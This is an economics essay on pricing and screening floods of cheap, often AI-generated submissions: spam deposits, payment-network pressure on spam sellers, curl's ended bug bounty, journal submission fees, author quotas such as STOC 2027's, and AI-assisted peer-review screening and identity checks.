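Suppose the deposit is 5 cents. A sender whose messages are welcome nine times in ten loses an average of half a cent per message, while a spammer loses nearly the full 5 cents. Much smaller deposits would have stopped bulk spam. A message from the Storm botnet earned about 0.0008 cents in sales, so a deposit of 0.01 cents would have made the spam unprofitable even if recipients claimed only one deposit in ten.

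*Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004) showed that a bond paid by the sender is sometimes better for recipients than a free, perfect filter. If an advertisement is worth 10 cents to the sender and wastes 3 cents' worth of the recipient's attention, a perfect filter blocks it. If the recipient instead receives the advertisement and keeps a 5-cent bond, the sender still gains 5 cents and the recipient gains 2 cents.

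The effect of charging senders depends on who receives the money. In 2006 Yahoo and AOL planned to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes. In BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, Van Alstyne predicted that this would reduce fraudulent email but increase advertising, because any company that paid could have its messages marked as legitimate.

A forfeited deposit is a transfer, and the spam that deposits prevent is a real saving. Hijacked computers are again the weakness, as Lim (2008) pointed out in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*. At the 47,000 messages a day that Laurie and Clayton assumed for each machine, a 5-cent deposit would cost the owner of an infected computer up to $2,350 a day. A spending limit on each account would contain the loss.

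### Cutting off the money

Spammers need a way to take payments from customers. Rao and Reiley report that three banks handled over 75% of payments in sampled spam sales. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) cites a related finding that three banks took payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of spam emails. A seller can replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank takes weeks, and the old bank may keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it had withheld to cover refunds.

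In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and companies began complaining about the merchant accounts of sellers who copied their brands. A company would place a test order and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and could fine the bank if it failed to act. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 selling operations for about two years by placing 429 successful orders of their own. The table shows what happened after a seller stopped using a merchant account.

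| Next outcome | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Sold through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints made pharmacies change banks but didn't make them more likely to close. Sellers of counterfeit software fared much worse. The software result rests on only 16 accounts, but messages on Russian-language forums support it, including one saying that "the sun is setting" on the trade. One large software maker had pursued every seller and every replacement account, while complaints against pharmacies were less consistent.

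The sellers adapted. Two software sellers kept their banks by no longer selling the complaining company's products. Pharmacies replaced brand names with generic ones, and the share of their payments filed under a false category, such as groceries or cosmetics, rose from about 10% to almost 50%. Some demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers. One advertiser for such a pharmacy complained that only about 10% of orders now went through.

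This remedy is cheap for the detector. A test order cost a few tens of dollars, while a closed account could cost the seller more than $1 million in withheld money. Email users paid nothing, although pharmacy customers lost some access to pills they wanted to buy. The method works only when the authorities can trace a payment and a company is willing to refuse it, so it does little against thefts by bank transfer and nothing against students or job applicants.

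Pressure on suppliers can also raise the generators' costs. After studying how criminals registered accounts in bulk, Google raised the black-market price of its accounts by 30% to 40% (Google, 2015). In the even contest, a 35% rise in the generator's unit cost cuts its success rate from 50% to 43% but reduces the two sides' spending by only 2%.

### When the detector pays the prize

Some detectors pay the prize themselves, so they can lower it. The curl project, which maintains a free program for transferring data, began paying rewards for reports of security flaws in 2019 and stopped on 31 January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said the main aim was to remove the incentive to send in badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. The share of reports that described a real flaw had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025.

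At those rates, the maintainers went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20. If each report takes an hour, they spent at least 13 more hours per flaw. The rewards were transfers, so cancelling them saves resources only because people write and read fewer reports. But honest researchers lose income and may stop looking for some flaws. Clarkesworld can't do the same because it attracts good stories by paying authors.

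### Submission fees

Academic journals face the same flood, and many charge for submissions. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 leading economics journals charged a submission fee, with a median of $143. Thirty-four of the top fifty journals charged a fee, compared with one of the bottom fifty.

Waiting for a decision is also a price. Suppose that publishing in a journal is worth $4,000 more to an author than publishing in the next one down, and that referees can handle half the papers that authors would send if entry were free. Authors differ only in their chances of acceptance, which are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the wait costs each author $1,000, Fourie's model gives

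Fee that matches papers to referees = $4,000 × (1 − 50% − 25%) = $1,000

If decisions were instant, the fee would have to be about $2,000. Replacing the wait with a higher fee therefore turns waste into a transfer, which could pay referees. If a journal charges $143 per submission, sends half its papers to referees and needs three reports on each, it collects about $95 per report.

A fee at one journal may only send papers to other journals. If half of rejected authors try again, up to a limit of five journals, each paper is submitted 1.94 times on average, or five times if all of them try again. Fourie shows that a fee saves referees' time across the profession only when authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that ask for fewer reports. Otherwise it moves the work to referees at lower-ranked journals.

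### Quotas and the STOC test

A quota on how many papers each author can submit makes authors choose their best work without anyone having to detect AI text. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) compares a quota with a fee that produces the same number of papers to review.

Suppose each author has ten papers, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reviewers can handle an average of two per author. In the last row of the table, the fee is 1.5 times as burdensome for half the authors as for the rest, perhaps because they have no research budget.

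| Rule | Papers from an author who can easily pay | Papers from an author who can't | Average quality reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of two | 2 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Fee that weighs equally on everyone | 2 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Fee that weighs more on half the authors | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.84 |

When a fee is equally hard for everyone to pay, it works better than the quota because an author with three excellent papers can submit all three. When the burden is unequal, better-funded authors submit weaker papers while others hold back good ones. With these numbers, the quota works better once the burden of the fee varies between authors by more than about 15% of its average. The gap widens as AI makes papers easier to write, because the fee must rise to keep the total down. If each author has twelve papers instead of ten, those who find it hard to pay submit nothing.

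Quotas depend on authors ranking their own papers correctly. Lawford cites evidence from a machine learning conference where authors' rankings predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. At another conference, authors gave their papers a median 70% chance of acceptance, but about 25% were accepted. This optimism doesn't affect a quota, which uses only the order of an author's papers.

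Adding reviewers helps less when submissions keep growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) finds that doubling a review system's capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years if the workload grows 30% a year. A binding limit on total submissions stops that growth, but a limit per author does so only while the number of authors stays the same.

For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five papers, made submissions and their authors' names public, and asked for a video of an author explaining each paper. Its public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, according to its program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*.

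The cap was probably too loose to affect most people. If papers have three authors on average, 1,000 people at the limit could produce all 1,665. Holding the total to 800 would have required fewer than 500 authors or a much lower cap. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the new rules, so the doubling doesn't prove the rules had no effect. But the videos do add work, about 8,300 hours in total for honest and careless authors if each video took five hours.

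Other institutions have set tighter limits. arXiv, the largest repository of research papers in physics, mathematics and computing, limits each person to two submissions a month from 1 October 2026. Its monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years to 40,363. The *California Management Review* found that its caps were not enough and added a fee in September 2026.

### Why AI screening can leave reviewers slower

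Software can also remove bad papers before a person reads them. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) distinguishes papers with errors, which software can often catch, from sound but unimportant papers, which pass every check of correctness. Cheap AI produces both kinds.

They model review as a queue in which the average wait is 1 divided by the gap between the number of papers reviewers can handle each week and the number that arrive. If reviewers can handle 10 papers a week and 9 arrive, the wait is one week. Suppose AI checks then remove 2 flawed papers a week and speed reviewers up to 11, which cuts the wait to a quarter of a week. If cheap writing tools also bring in 3.5 sound but unimportant papers a week, 10.5 reach the reviewers and the wait rises to two weeks, twice the original wait, even though the checks work as intended.

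Screening can also be inaccurate. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

Their other proposal is to stop rewarding polish. When reviewers reward good presentation, a fall in the cost of polish draws authors' effort away from research. In one of their numerical examples, a fall of a fifth makes authors do less research for a journal than for a platform that only runs automated checks. The example requires polish to cost very little compared with research, so it shows that this can happen but not that it is common. A review form that asks about the contribution before the overall verdict costs almost nothing and reduces the reward for polish. Reviewers lose some accuracy when they give polish less weight, because well-presented papers do tend to come from abler authors.

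### Verified identity and hard evidence

Quotas work only if one person can't pose as several, and that requires identity checks. The cost depends on how often people have to repeat them. A five-minute document check takes about $2 worth of a person's time at $25 an hour. If one check covers a hundred later submissions, the cost is 2 cents per submission, but if every employer or website runs its own, honest people lose $2 worth of time on each check.

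Generators respond to identity checks by using other people's identities. The Arizona laptop scheme used the identities of 68 Americans, so victims of identity theft bear part of the cost of the checks. Checks also exclude honest users. If one in a hundred lacks the right documents and loses something worth $500, the average loss is $5 per user, more than twice the value of the time a check takes. Other users refuse the checks, as the illicit pharmacies found when they asked for identity documents, although their customers had unusual reasons for secrecy.

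Stored documents create a further risk. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders who breached a contractor may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A check that confirms only that a person is unique, without keeping a copy of the document, would reduce this risk.

Even a perfect identity check shows only who submitted something, not whether that person can do the work. A supervised exam or work trial provides hard evidence of ability but takes the detector's time. In the signalling example, a trial that a less able applicant would find too costly to pass cut each able applicant's spending from 80 to 20. The trial therefore reduces total waste if it costs the employer less than 60 per able applicant. But the applicants keep that saving while the employer pays for the trial, so an employer may keep asking for letters even when trials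 would waste less.
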